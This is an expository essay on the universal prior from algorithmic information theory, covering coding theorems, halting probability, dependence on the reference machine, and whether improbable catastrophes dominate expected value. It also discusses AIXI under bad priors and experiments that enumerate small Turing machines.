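# The universal prior over programs: how likely a random program is to produce a given outcome, and whether unlikely extremes dominate expected value

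## Programs, coin flips and the universal prior

The universal prior is a probability distribution over everything a computer program could output. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how complex an object is by the length of the programs that produce it. The universal prior of an outcome is the chance that a computer produces it when each bit of the program is chosen by flipping a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on inductive inference, proposed the idea in the 1960s as a set of probabilities to start from when making predictions, before any evidence comes in.

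Suppose coin flips write a program and a machine runs it. Each extra bit in the program requires one more flip to land the right way, which halves the program's probability. Outcomes that only long programs can produce are therefore very improbable, but terrible ones can still matter when making a decision. Decision theory usually ranks choices by expected value, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it is and adds the results. A one-in-a-million chance of a loss then counts as much as a certain loss a millionth the size. How much the worst outcomes affect expected value thus depends on where the probabilities come from and how fast they fall.

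### Programs that mark their own end

The construction needs a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer given a description of it, much as an interpreter written in one programming language can run programs written in another. The theory fixes one universal machine, the reference machine, and measures every program length relative to it. Another choice would shift the lengths by a bounded amount.

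Gregory Chaitin, in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), describes a suitable kind of machine. It reads a program of 0s and 1s from left to right on a read-only tape and uses a second tape for intermediate work. A computation succeeds only if the machine halts with its reading head on the last square of the program. The machine may not run past that square, so the program itself has to contain the information about where it ends.

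If a program p succeeds, any longer program that starts with p fails, because the machine still halts at the end of p and leaves the extra bits unread. The valid programs for such a machine are therefore prefix-free, meaning that none is the beginning of another.

Chaitin's universal machine counts the zeros on its tape before the first 1. If there are i zeros, it imitates machine number i from a list of all possible machines and treats the rest of the tape as that machine's program. Imitating machine number 20 therefore takes 21 extra bits, however long that program is.

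Being prefix-free is what allows the weights to act as probabilities. The coin supplies an endless row of bits, of which the machine reads only as many as it needs. Put a binary point in front of the row and it becomes a number between 0 and 1. The rows that start with 10 are the numbers from 1/2 to 3/4, an interval of length 1/4, and in general the rows that start with an n-bit program fill an interval of length 2^-n. If no program is the beginning of another, no two of these intervals overlap. They all lie between 0 and 1, so their total length is at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality:

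Σ 2^-|p| ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all valid programs p, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The quantity 2^-|p| is the weight of the program, which is also the chance of producing it by coin flips. If every string of bits were a valid program, there would be 2^n programs of length n with a weight of 2^-n each, every length would contribute 1, and the total would be infinite.

The inequality also works in reverse. If the weights of a list of lengths add up to no more than 1, prefix-free codewords of those lengths can be assigned one at a time, without knowing the rest of the list. Chaitin credits the proof he sketches to N. J. Pippenger. Each codeword gets the leftmost free interval of the right size. The free space then always consists of intervals of different sizes, growing from left to right, and an assignment can fail only if it needs more than all the space that remains. The coding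 theorem below depends on this result.

### The probability of an outcome and its shortest program

Several programs may produce the same outcome, so the universal prior adds up their weights. For an outcome x,

m(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, over all programs p that output x.

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. (Chaitin writes P and H for the same two quantities.)

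A machine with only four programs shows how the definitions work. It is far from universal, but one can compute everything about it by hand.

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | A |
| 10 | 1/4 | B |
| 110 | 1/8 | A |
| 111 | 1/8 | C |

Half the time the first flip is 0, and the machine outputs A and stops. If the first flip is 1, it reads a second bit. If that bit is 0, it outputs B. If it is 1, the machine reads a third bit, which decides between A and C. Two programs produce A, so m(A) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, while m(B) = 1/4 and m(C) = 1/8. The probabilities add up to 1 because every sequence of flips leads to some output. The complexities are K(A) = 1, K(B) = 2 and K(C) = 3.

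For B and C the probability is exactly 2^-K. For A it is a little more, 5/8 against 1/2, because of the second program. On a universal machine every outcome has infinitely many programs, most of them roundabout, and one might expect the surplus to become large. It does not. The coding theorem states that there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

2^-K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^c × 2^-K(x).

The left half follows immediately, because the shortest program for x is one of the programs in the sum and contributes 2^-K(x) by itself. Chaitin's argument for the right half goes roughly as follows. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time. Whenever a program halts with output x, the algorithm adds that program's weight to a running total for x, which approaches m(x) from below. Each time the total exceeds a further power of two, 2^-n, the algorithm requests a codeword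 of length n + 1 for x. The weights of the codewords requested for x form a geometric series that adds up to at most m(x). The weights requested for all outcomes therefore add up to at most 1, so by the converse of Kraft's inequality all the codewords can be assigned.

The result is a new prefix-free machine on which the shortest codeword for x is at most two bits longer than -log2 m(x). The reference machine can simulate this machine using a fixed number of extra bits per program, so K(x) exceeds -log2 m(x) by at most a constant.

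The theorem implies that an outcome with no short program cannot be likely merely because many long programs produce it. Suppose N programs for x have lengths within n bits of the shortest. Each has weight at least 2^-(K(x)+n), and their combined weight is at most m(x), which the theorem bounds by 2^(-K(x)+c), so N is at most 2^(n+c).

The match between probability and shortest description holds for finite outputs, but it may not hold for everything we might want to assign probabilities to. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang considers hypotheses, which are probabilistic laws that could generate a whole history. He defines a hypothesis's probability as the chance that coin flips produce any code for it, and he thinks the match probably fails in this case. The proof above requires recognizing when a program has produced x, but no algorithm can check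 in general whether two programs define the same law.

### The probability that goes missing

On the four-program machine, every sequence of flips led to an output. If the machine instead looped forever on 111, it would never output C. The probabilities of A and B would still be 5/8 and 1/4, so the total would be 7/8 rather than 1.

A universal machine always loses some probability to programs that never halt, because some of the machines it imitates never halt. The probability that a coin-flip program halts is called the halting probability, usually written Ω, and it equals the sum of m(x) over all x. Chaitin proved that the binary digits of Ω are random in the sense that any program that outputs the first n of them must be at least n − c bits long, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n.

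The reason is that knowing the first n digits of Ω would let us determine which programs up to n bits long ever halt, and Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Given those digits, we can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that halt, until the total reaches the number formed by the n digits. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running then will run forever, because if it halted, its weight of at least 2^-n would push the total above Ω.

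The universal prior has the same difficulty. One can approximate m(x) from below by running programs and adding the weights of those that have output x so far. But one can never know how much weight remains to be added, since a short program that has run for a billion steps without halting may still halt with output x and raise the total considerably. In technical terms, m is lower semi-computable but not computable.

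### Outputs that never end

To predict a record that keeps growing, the theory uses a slightly different machine. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the standard version, a monotone machine, which reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits as it goes, and can never take back a bit it has written. The relevant quantity is M(x), the chance that the machine's output begins with x, rather than the chance that it outputs exactly x and halts. M(x) is the total weight of all inputs that make the machine write x, with each input cut off at the point where the last bit of x appears so that none is counted twice.

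In an ordinary probability distribution the chance of x would be the chance of x followed by 0 plus the chance of x followed by 1. Here the machine may write x and then fall silent for good, so the two continuations can add up to less:

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x).

Mathematicians call such a function a semi-measure. Some writers interpret the shortfall as the probability that the world ends after x. Sterkenburg finds this strained, since anyone who took such an ending seriously could encode it in the sequence as one more thing to predict. He regards the shortfall mainly as a technical compromise. Solomonoff proposed rescaling the numbers so that they add up properly, but then one can no longer approximate them steadily from below.

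The coding theorem is also a little weaker for streams. The length of the shortest input that makes the machine write x is a good guide to M(x), but Sterkenburg points out that it does not determine M(x) to within a constant factor, as K(x) does for m(x). Finite outputs are mostly simpler to work with in the arguments about expected value.

### Domination

The word "universal" refers to one property in particular. Take any prefix-free machine C, and let P_C(x) be the chance that a coin-flip program makes C output x. The reference machine can imitate C after reading some fixed prefix of c bits. The coin produces that prefix with probability 2^-c, and from then on everything happens as it would on C. So for every x,

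m(x) ≥ 2^-c × P_C(x).

Chaitin proves this even for universal machines that satisfy only the weaker condition that every program for C has a counterpart at most c bits longer. Several programs for C might then share one counterpart, so the simple argument fails, and he uses the coding theorem instead.

The universal prior therefore dominates every computable distribution. For any computable distribution Q, the converse of Kraft's inequality provides a machine on which each x has a codeword of about -log2 Q(x) bits, and the reference machine can imitate that machine too. If a computable model takes 20 bits to specify and gives an outcome a one-in-a-thousand chance, the outcome's universal probability is at least about one in a billion. The same reasoning applies to streams. A machine that copies its input to its output gives every n-bit beginning x a probability of 2^-n, so M(x) can't fall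 below 2^-n by more than a constant factor, even if x has no pattern.

Domination is very useful for prediction. Sterkenburg measures a predictor's loss by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. He shows that if a mixture gives a rival predictor an initial weight w, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds the rival's by at most -log w. With a weight of 2^-20, the difference is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. But domination also makes terrible outcomes harder to dismiss, because it sets a lower bound on probabilities without setting an upper bound. If a simple and ordinary model of the world gives a disaster a fair chance, the universal prior cannot give that disaster a negligible probability.

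### Learning from observations

Evidence changes the prior through Bayes' rule, which removes every program whose output conflicts with the evidence and scales up the weights of the rest so that they add up to 1, keeping their ratios the same. For example, suppose one learns that the output of the four-program machine was not B. Programs 0, 110 and 111 remain, and their weights rise from 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Outcome A now has probability 5/6 and C has 1/6.

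For a stream, the probability that the next bit is 1 after a record x is M(x1)/M(x). Lang derives a well-known bound on the errors of these predictions. Suppose the observations come from a lower semi-computable law under which the sequence never stops. Then the expected prediction errors, summed over the infinite future, are at most the negative logarithm of that law's prior weight. Because this sum is finite, the errors must tend to zero.

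No computable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences. Given any such predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns by computing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half, and making that the next bit. Sterkenburg traces this argument to Hilary Putnam. The universal predictor escapes it only because it is incomputable. Its predictions are even harder to approximate than M itself, since an approximation to the ratio M(x1)/M(x) may move up or down as the calculation proceeds. In a 2009 abstract, included in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff maintained that incomputability in no way inhibits practical use. Sterkenburg replies, in effect, that any computable approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal predictor attractive, and that almost any method counts as an approximation under some choice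 of reference machine.

Sterkenburg's argument is the stronger one for practical forecasting. It matters less for expected value, because bounds on a sum's terms are often enough to show whether the sum is finite or infinite, and we can get such bounds from the coding theorem and domination without computing m(x).

### Who contributed what

Several people arrived at parts of the theory from different directions. According to Gács and Vitányi's *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff joined the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mainly by the military, in about 1958. He wanted a general method of inductive inference. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he proposed four models, one of which gave each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce it. He admitted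 that the paper contained few rigorous results, and he thought it likely that the first model was equivalent to the other three.

Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the length of the shortest program in 1965 through information theory and randomness, as a measure of how much information a single object contains. Sterkenburg counts Chaitin, who began publishing on program length in the 1960s, as the third independent founder. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin then made Solomonoff's prior rigorous around 1970, using semi-measures and approximation from below.

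Chaitin's 1975 paper made the prefix-free requirement central because earlier definitions of complexity led to formulas with awkward error terms. Under this requirement, the complexity of a pair of objects equals, up to a constant, the complexity of the first plus the complexity of the second given a shortest program for the first, just as entropies add in information theory.

### Expected value under the prior

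Prediction needs only the probabilities. A decision also needs a utility function U, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The badness of an outcome is the size of the loss in it, that is, its utility with the sign reversed. The expected value under the universal prior is the sum of probability times utility,

Σ m(x) × U(x), over all outcomes x,

or, grouping by program instead of by outcome, the sum of 2^-|p| × U(output of p) over all programs that halt. The two sums agree as long as the terms shrink fast enough for their order not to matter. After some observations, the conditional probabilities take the place of m(x). To compare two actions, compute the sum once for each, with a utility function that reflects what the action does to each outcome.

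If a program never halts, one can treat "no output" as an outcome with its own utility, or exclude the program and divide the remaining probabilities by Ω. Dividing by Ω scales every expected value by the same positive factor, so it does not change how two actions rank or whether the sum is finite.

On the four-program machine, let A have a utility of 10, B a utility of 0 and C a utility of -80. The expected value is 5/8 × 10 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × (-80) = 6.25 - 10 = -3.75. It is negative even though A is the most likely outcome, because C is eight times as bad as A is good, while A is only five times as likely as C.

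With four programs the sum is always finite. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, so the sum may diverge, meaning that it never settles on a finite number. Kraft's inequality keeps the total weight at or below 1, but it does not limit the utilities that multiply those weights.

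## Why any particular complex outcome has low probability

The total weight of all valid programs is at most 1, so only a few outcomes can have a large share of it. Suppose N outcomes each have a universal probability of at least 2^-k. Together they account for at least N × 2^-k, and since this cannot exceed 1,

N ≤ 2^k.

By the counting bound, at most 1,024 outcomes can have a probability of 2^-10 (about one in a thousand) or more, and at most about a million can have a probability of 2^-20 or more. A universal machine has infinitely many possible outputs, so for any threshold above zero, all but finitely many of them have a lower probability.

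There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, or about 10^301. At most 2^900 of them can have a universal probability of 2^-900 or more, which is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. A 1,000-bit string generated by coin tosses therefore almost certainly has a universal probability below 2^-900.

The bound holds for any probability distribution over any set of outcomes, because its proof doesn't depend on programs. It doesn't identify which outcomes are likely. For the universal prior, the coding theorem shows that the likely outcomes are those with short programs, so a complex outcome must be improbable.

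### Monkeys at a typewriter and at a computer

If a monkey types at random on a typewriter with only two keys, 0 and 1, every string of 1,000 bits has the same probability, 2^-1000. If the reference machine instead runs what the monkey types as a program, the possible 1,000-bit outputs no longer have equal probabilities.

A program that prints the 1,000-bit alternating string 010101... needs a loop, the pattern 01 and the number 500, which might fit into 50 bits in a compact programming language. A string made by 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program that short. To produce it, random typing would have to yield an instruction to copy what follows, then the length, then the 1,000 bits themselves, which might take 1,030 bits in all. A program for the first 1,000 binary digits of π falls between these two in length, because it can calculate the digits instead of listing them.

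| String of 1,000 bits | Probability at the typewriter | Program length (rough guess) | Probability at the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 2^-1000 | 50 bits | about 2^-50 |
| Binary digits of π | 2^-1000 | 200 bits | about 2^-200 |
| Coin tosses | 2^-1000 | 1,030 bits | about 2^-1030 |

At a billion attempts per second, counting only the time spent typing, the monkey at the computer would need about 13 days on average to type the 50-bit program. The monkey at the typewriter would need about 10^292 seconds to type that program's output directly, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. For the coin-tossed string, the monkey at the computer is less likely to succeed than the one at the typewriter, by a factor of 2^30 (about a billion), because it must also type the copying instruction correctly.

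The digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests of randomness, so a string can look unpatterned and still have a short program. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber describes a universe in which a short pseudo-random generator supplies every apparently random event, so a finite program computes the entire history even though much of it looks like noise from inside. He predicts that events such as radioactive decay in our own universe also follow a short, fast algorithm of this sort, though he grants that the pattern is not yet known. If he is wrong and these events are truly random, the history of our universe resembles the last row of the table, but is far longer.

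### A particular outcome and a kind of outcome

The counting bound limits the probability of single outcomes. But a class of outcomes may have so many members that it is likely as a whole, even though each member is extremely improbable.

The copying program's instruction and length take 30 bits, which the coin produces with probability 2^-30. The program then outputs the next 1,000 flips, whatever they are. Strings of 1,000 bits therefore have a total probability of at least 2^-30, although a typical one has a probability of only about 2^-1030. The two figures are consistent because there are 2^1000 such strings, and 2^1000 × 2^-1030 = 2^-30.

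In general, suppose a program with a fixed part of k bits goes on to read further coin flips and always outputs a member of some class A. Then

Σ m(x) ≥ 2^-k, over all x in A.

If the program outputs a member of A only a fraction q of the time, the lower bound is q × 2^-k, by the same domination argument that applies to a single outcome.

One can often find such a program for a class without knowing any of its members. Suppose a program of k bits can tell whether any given string belongs to the class. A slightly longer program can test all strings in order and output the first that passes. If the class has any members, its probability is at least about 2^-k, up to a constant factor for the search routine. So any possible kind of outcome that is simple to recognize has a reasonable share of the prior, however complicated most of its members are. In an extreme example from Schmidhuber, most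 real numbers have no finite description, because there are only countably many such descriptions, yet a short program that never halts can compute every finite beginning of every real number.

The probability also depends heavily on whether the output must equal a given string or only contain it. Let s be a string of 1,000 bits generated by coin tosses, with a probability of about 2^-1030 under the universal prior. A short program can print every string of up to 1,000 bits, one after another, so its output contains s somewhere. The class of outputs that contain s is therefore far more probable than s itself. Similarly, a large and simple world can contain very complicated things without needing a longer program.

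### A world containing suffering

An exact history of a world is far less probable than a general kind of outcome, such as a world containing suffering. Suppose that a world's laws and starting state take 1,000 bits to write down, and that a billion fair yes-or-no random events then determine how it develops. Specifying an exact history takes those 1,000 bits plus one bit for each event, so its probability is roughly 2^-1,000,001,000. But all the histories that these laws and this starting state can produce have a combined probability of at least 2^-1000. If suffering occurs in a quarter of them, worlds containing suffering have a probability of at least 2^-1002.

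That is still tiny, but it is the probability before any evidence. Suppose observations then rule out nearly everything except this set of laws. When Bayes' rule scales up the remaining probabilities, the factor of 2^-1000 cancels, and the probability of suffering becomes about one in four. The exact history still has a probability of about 2^-1,000,000,000, as does every other history of the same length, good or bad.

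Schmidhuber makes a similar distinction. Given that you exist, the probability that your universe contains you is 1. But many universes may contain you, and the probability that yours is a particular one of them is proportional to that universe's prior probability. He concludes that any particular history is highly unlikely if truly random events help to determine it, even when the laws are simple.

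*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), a debate about a theory in which algorithmic probability determines what an observer experiences next, contains a theorem about kinds of outcomes rather than particular ones. It applies to any computable probabilistic world W with a computable rule that picks out one observer's data within it. Together, W and the rule give probabilities for that data, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes them. With probability at least 2^-K, the observer's prospects will come to match those in W. The theorem covers every run of experience typical of W, so the probability depends on the length of the laws and the rule, but not on the random details. The rule adds to the length and has to be included when asking what will happen to a given person, but not when asking whether a world contains suffering at all.

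An argument from complexity therefore works only against a fully specified catastrophe. If one particular hell takes a million bits to describe, and no shorter program can produce it, its prior probability on an ordinary machine is about 2^-1,000,000. The probability that some hell or other occurs could be far higher, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that generates hells of any description. That length is unknown, but it may be a few thousand bits or fewer. Our own world puts an upper bound on the length needed for suffering in general, since suffering has arisen here under laws that physicists can write down fairly briefly.

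### How much the reference machine matters

All of these figures depend on the reference machine. Let U and V be two universal machines. If the shortest prefix that makes U imitate V has c bits, then for every x

K_U(x) ≤ c + K_V(x).

The same holds with U and V exchanged, usually with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem: complexities on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, and probabilities differ by at most a constant factor. *Law without law* (2017) explains that algorithmic information theorists use inequalities of this kind to justify picking a universal machine arbitrarily and defining everything relative to it.

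McQueen and Müller illustrate the strength of this result with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 51% of the time. Their probabilities of landing n heads in a row differ by a factor of 1.02^n, which passes 10^30 after about 3,500 heads and grows without limit. For any two universal priors, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to a string stays below a fixed bound, however long the string is.

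But a constant factor may be very large. A difference of 100 bits in program length, or twelve and a half characters of ordinary computer text, is a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. An interpreter that lets one practical language run programs in another is usually much longer. At a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits, the factor is about 10^2400. This does not matter much for strings that are millions of bits long, where the added length is small compared with the complexity. Müller notes in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* that it does matter in physics and artificial intelligence, where the strings are often short. It also matters when estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because a factor of 10^30 is the difference between one in a hundred and one in 10^32.

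### Giving a chosen catastrophe a short code

One can make any single outcome as probable as one likes by choosing the right machine. Müller takes a string s of a million bits generated by coin tosses. On a natural universal machine, U_nice, its probability is about 2^-1,000,000. He then defines another machine, U_bad, which outputs s if the first bit of its program is 0. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program as U_nice would. U_bad is universal because it can do everything U_nice can with programs one bit longer, but the probability of s on U_bad is more than 1/2.

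Let x be a description of some catastrophe. To bring its probability even closer to 1, build a machine that looks at up to n opening bits. As soon as it meets a 0 among them, it outputs x and halts. If all n bits are 1, it runs the rest of the program on the original machine U. The programs 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to n bits, all produce x, and their weights add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which comes to 1 − 2^-n. The new probability of x is therefore

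1 − 2^-n + 2^-n × m_U(x),

and every other outcome has its old probability multiplied by 2^-n. With n = 10, the catastrophe has a probability of over 99.9%. If we give the short programs to some harmless outcome instead, the catastrophe becomes 2^n times less probable than before. With n = 100 that is a reduction by a factor of 10^30.

Evidence helps only if it conflicts with x. If the observations so far fit the catastrophe as well as they fit its rivals, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities at the value the rigged machine set.

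The construction is consistent with the invariance theorem. U_bad can simulate U_nice with one extra bit, but U_nice can simulate U_bad only if its program includes all of s, which takes about a million bits. The theorem's constant for these two machines is therefore about a million bits, large enough to account for the whole change.

The counting bound holds on every machine. Even on the rigged one, at most 2^k outcomes have a probability of 2^-k or more, so almost every outcome is improbable. Changing the machine also doesn't affect whether an expected value is finite, because it multiplies each probability by a factor between two fixed positive limits, which cannot turn an infinite sum of losses into a finite one. But it can change which outcomes are likely. If we give any machine a final step that swaps the outputs "catastrophe" and "nothing much happens", the set of probabilities stays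 the same, but those two outcomes exchange probabilities.

### More evidence and computable approximations

Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that evidence eventually removes such differences. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so any event with positive probability under one has positive probability under the other. A theorem of Bayesian statistics then guarantees that, with probability 1, the largest difference between their predictions about the future shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same observations.

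The forecasts are guaranteed to converge eventually, but not by any particular time. Suppose two machines are 100 bits apart. The invariance theorem allows their priors to agree on every forecast for a million days and then assign a catastrophe on the next day probabilities of 1/2 and 4 × 10^-31. That single event can account for the entire factor of 2^100 by which the priors may differ. Eventual convergence is therefore little help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

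This reply also conflicts with the usual defense of an incomputable prior, that we can use computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Worse, if one prior assigns positive probability to an event that the other rules out, it must also assign positive probability to the two ending in total disagreement, even when both are updated on the same evidence.

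Defenders can therefore rely on convergence only if they use the ideal prior, which no person or machine can compute. If they use an approximation instead, they lose the guarantee that the choice of reference machine will stop mattering. They must also choose an approximation method, and that choice may never stop mattering either.

One way out of the dilemma is to treat the ideal prior as our real beliefs and approximations as only tools for reporting them. But a physical agent is presumably computable, so it is doubtful that it can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense. Another way out is to admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but only because we had excluded some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. Subjective Bayesians never expected a prior to be free of personal assumptions, so the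 dilemma does not trouble them. Their answer seems the most defensible, but it means a probability of catastrophe computed from an approximate universal prior partly reflects the assumptions of whoever chose the machine.

### Agents that act on a bad prior

The convergence argument applies to predictors, which see what happens next whether or not they predicted it, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, because of this, a bad choice of machine can permanently harm an agent's performance. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less.

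Their simpler example works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The rigged machine first reads m random bits and flips each of the agent's m actions whose corresponding bit is 1. The agent's actions then don't affect what it should expect to see, so AIXI assigns every policy the same expected value. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, because all its programs are longer than m bits and each lifetime needs a different machine.

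The other example, the dogmatic prior, is more disturbing. It can be built from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε. The construction uses an environment that behaves exactly like the original universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation, an outcome called "hell". The new prior mixes this environment with the original mixture in the proportion 1 to ε. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can change that proportion.

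With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns the hell environment a probability of about 99%. Deviating from the policy earns nothing there and at most 1 under the original mixture, so the expected value of deviating is at most about 0.0099. If following the policy is worth 0.02, the agent will follow it, even if the original mixture predicts the maximum reward for deviating. It will deviate only if the policy's expected value falls to roughly ε. In a task that rewards correct predictions, such an agent may stick to a policy that gets a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half of them right.

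This is a clear case of an unlikely extreme controlling a decision without infinite losses, since rewards range only from 0 to 1. It happens because the prior gives one bad outcome a large weight and the policy never tests whether that outcome is real.

Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a measure of intelligence that averages rewards over all computable environments, if the machine is chosen to suit that policy. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

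One remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter cite Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose average performance over time approaches the best possible, whichever universal machine is used. But BayesExp has to try actions even when it calculates that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so if the predicted hell is real, exploring will lead the agent into it. The agent can also meet the performance standard by entering a trap, because no action available there would do better.

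Another remedy is to require that the chosen machine and some reference machine be able to imitate each other with short prefixes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects, as Leike and Hutter do, that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. The requirement would exclude Müller's U_bad, which needs a million-bit prefix, but it is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the original one. For the original machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the prefix mainly has to describe the original machine, the policy and ε, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description.

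### Looking for a natural machine

Müller tried to find out which machines are natural by letting them imitate each other at random. He had noticed that U_bad can easily imitate U_nice, but the reverse is very hard. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. If so, a random walk among universal machines should spend most of its time at the natural ones.

Each step of the walk feeds one random bit to the current machine. A machine that has already read a 0 may process later input differently, so it counts as a new machine. The walk moves only to universal machines, so if only one of the two possible bits leads to one, the walk takes that bit. Müller hoped that the share of time spent at each machine would converge to a fixed value in the long run. He could then have averaged a string's probability over all machines, weighted by those shares, to get a figure that doesn't depend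 on the choice of machine.

Müller proved that no such shares exist. In one series of universal machines, M1, M2, M3 and so on, each M_i turns into the next unless its next i input bits are all 0. The chance of moving on is 1/2 from M1, 3/4 from M2 and 7/8 from M3, and the product of these chances along the series approaches about 0.289. A walk that starts at M1 therefore has at least about a 28.9% chance of running along the series forever, and it never settles into a steady pattern. He compares the construction to a computer virus, since each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

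For some restricted sets of machines the walk does converge, and the averages then remove some of the arbitrariness. If every machine in the set has a counterpart that outputs the same strings with 0 and 1 exchanged, then a string and its complement get equal probability. But the set still has to be chosen. Müller proves that if the walk converges for one set, it also converges for the set made by applying any fixed computable relabeling to the outputs of all its machines, and the method provides no basis for preferring either set.

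Leike and Hutter call Müller's attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine remarkable but unsuccessful. Müller himself believes that every such attempt will fail in the same way. To assign a complexity to the state of a box of gas, for example, one must first encode the state as a string. The string may list the positions before the velocities or the velocities before the positions, and each encoding is a relabeling of the other. Most people would agree that some encodings are more natural than others, and that a code which swaps a catastrophe with an uneventful afternoon is not a natural one. But expressing this judgment mathematically requires a measure of how simple an encoding is, and such a measure also depends on a machine.

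In his 2026 exchange with McQueen, Müller takes a more modest position, counting as predictions of his theory only statements that hold for every universal machine, with the machine kept fixed as more data come in. These are mostly statements about long strings, and he admits that there is no exact rule for how long the strings must be. By this standard, one can legitimately claim that almost every outcome is improbable, but one must specify the machine to claim that a particular catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion.

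### Averaging over machines

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts a prior on the machines themselves. His main purpose is to describe how an ideal learner would extrapolate from a whole dataset of sequences, as language models do in training, but the proposal also looks like a way to avoid choosing a machine. Each universal machine U gets a positive weight H(U), and the probability of x is the average

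Σ H(U) × P_U(x), over all universal machines U,

where P_U is the universal prior on machine U. Young calls H the hyperprior.

Young's main theorem shows that every such average is an ordinary universal prior on some single machine, and that every ordinary universal prior is such an average. The first half holds because a single machine can use its first coin flips to select another machine and then run it. To prove the second half, Young takes any ordinary universal prior and subtracts a small multiple of some existing average over all machines. The remainder, scaled up, is itself an ordinary universal prior. Putting nearly all the hyperprior's weight on this new prior and the rest on the old average gives back the original prior. Including non-universal machines in the hyperprior does not change the class of possible results.

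Young accepts that his method depends on the hyperprior just as the older one depends on the machine. However, as the dataset grows, the hyperprior shifts toward machines that predict it well. The total excess error, in bits, stays below the negative logarithm of the weight that H originally gave to the true source, so the average excess error per sequence falls to zero. But the limit on the total may be arbitrarily large, for the same reason as before.

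A hyperprior may give half its weight to the rigged machine from earlier, which outputs the catastrophe whenever it finds a 0 among its first ten bits. The average then gives the catastrophe a probability of almost 1/2 before any evidence. A more sensible hyperprior would give that machine very little weight because its description has to include the whole catastrophe, but the length of that description again depends on the language we write it in.

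## What happens when programs are drawn at random and run

Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, but people can run many small programs and count their outputs. These experiments show what a typical random program does. They also give some idea of how long a program must be before it does anything interesting, and therefore how many random draws it would take to find such a program by chance.

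### Running every small Turing machine

A Turing machine is a very simple computer whose head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols. At each step the machine is in one of n states, which, together with the symbol under the head, determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. With two symbols there are (4n + 2)^(2n) possible machines, which is about 11 billion for four states and 2.66 × 10^13 for five.

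Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, covered all five-state machines. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and its output is the contents of the cells its head has visited when it halts. The researchers skipped machines whose behavior they could infer from symmetry or that plainly could not halt, and they stopped any others still running after 500 steps. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors.

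The cutoff is exact for four-state machines, because any still running after 107 steps will never halt. The paper's counts imply the following shares of all 11 billion four-state machines.

| What the machine does | Share |
|---|---|
| Halts on its first step, with a single 0 or 1 as output | 11.1% |
| Halts later | 16.0% |
| Repeats its first instruction forever | 22.2% |
| Starts differently, but has no instruction to halt | 29.2% |
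| Has such an instruction, but runs off along the tape in one direction | 14.5% |
| Repeats the same two steps forever | 0.3% |
| Runs forever in some way that these simple checks miss | 6.7% |

So about 27% halt, and two-fifths of those do so immediately. Most of the others get stuck in some obvious way.

The five-state machines that halted produced only 99,608 different strings. The most common were 1 and 0, followed by the four strings of two bits. Among strings of seven bits, 1111111 and 0000000 were the most common, followed by strings such as 1111110, while 1110100 was in the rarest group. The frequencies for four-state and five-state machines agreed very closely. These results are encouraging for the coding theorem, whose unknown constant could easily have hidden any preference for simplicity in strings this short. But the experiment gives equal weight to every machine with the same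 number of states, so its frequencies are only an analogue of the universal prior.

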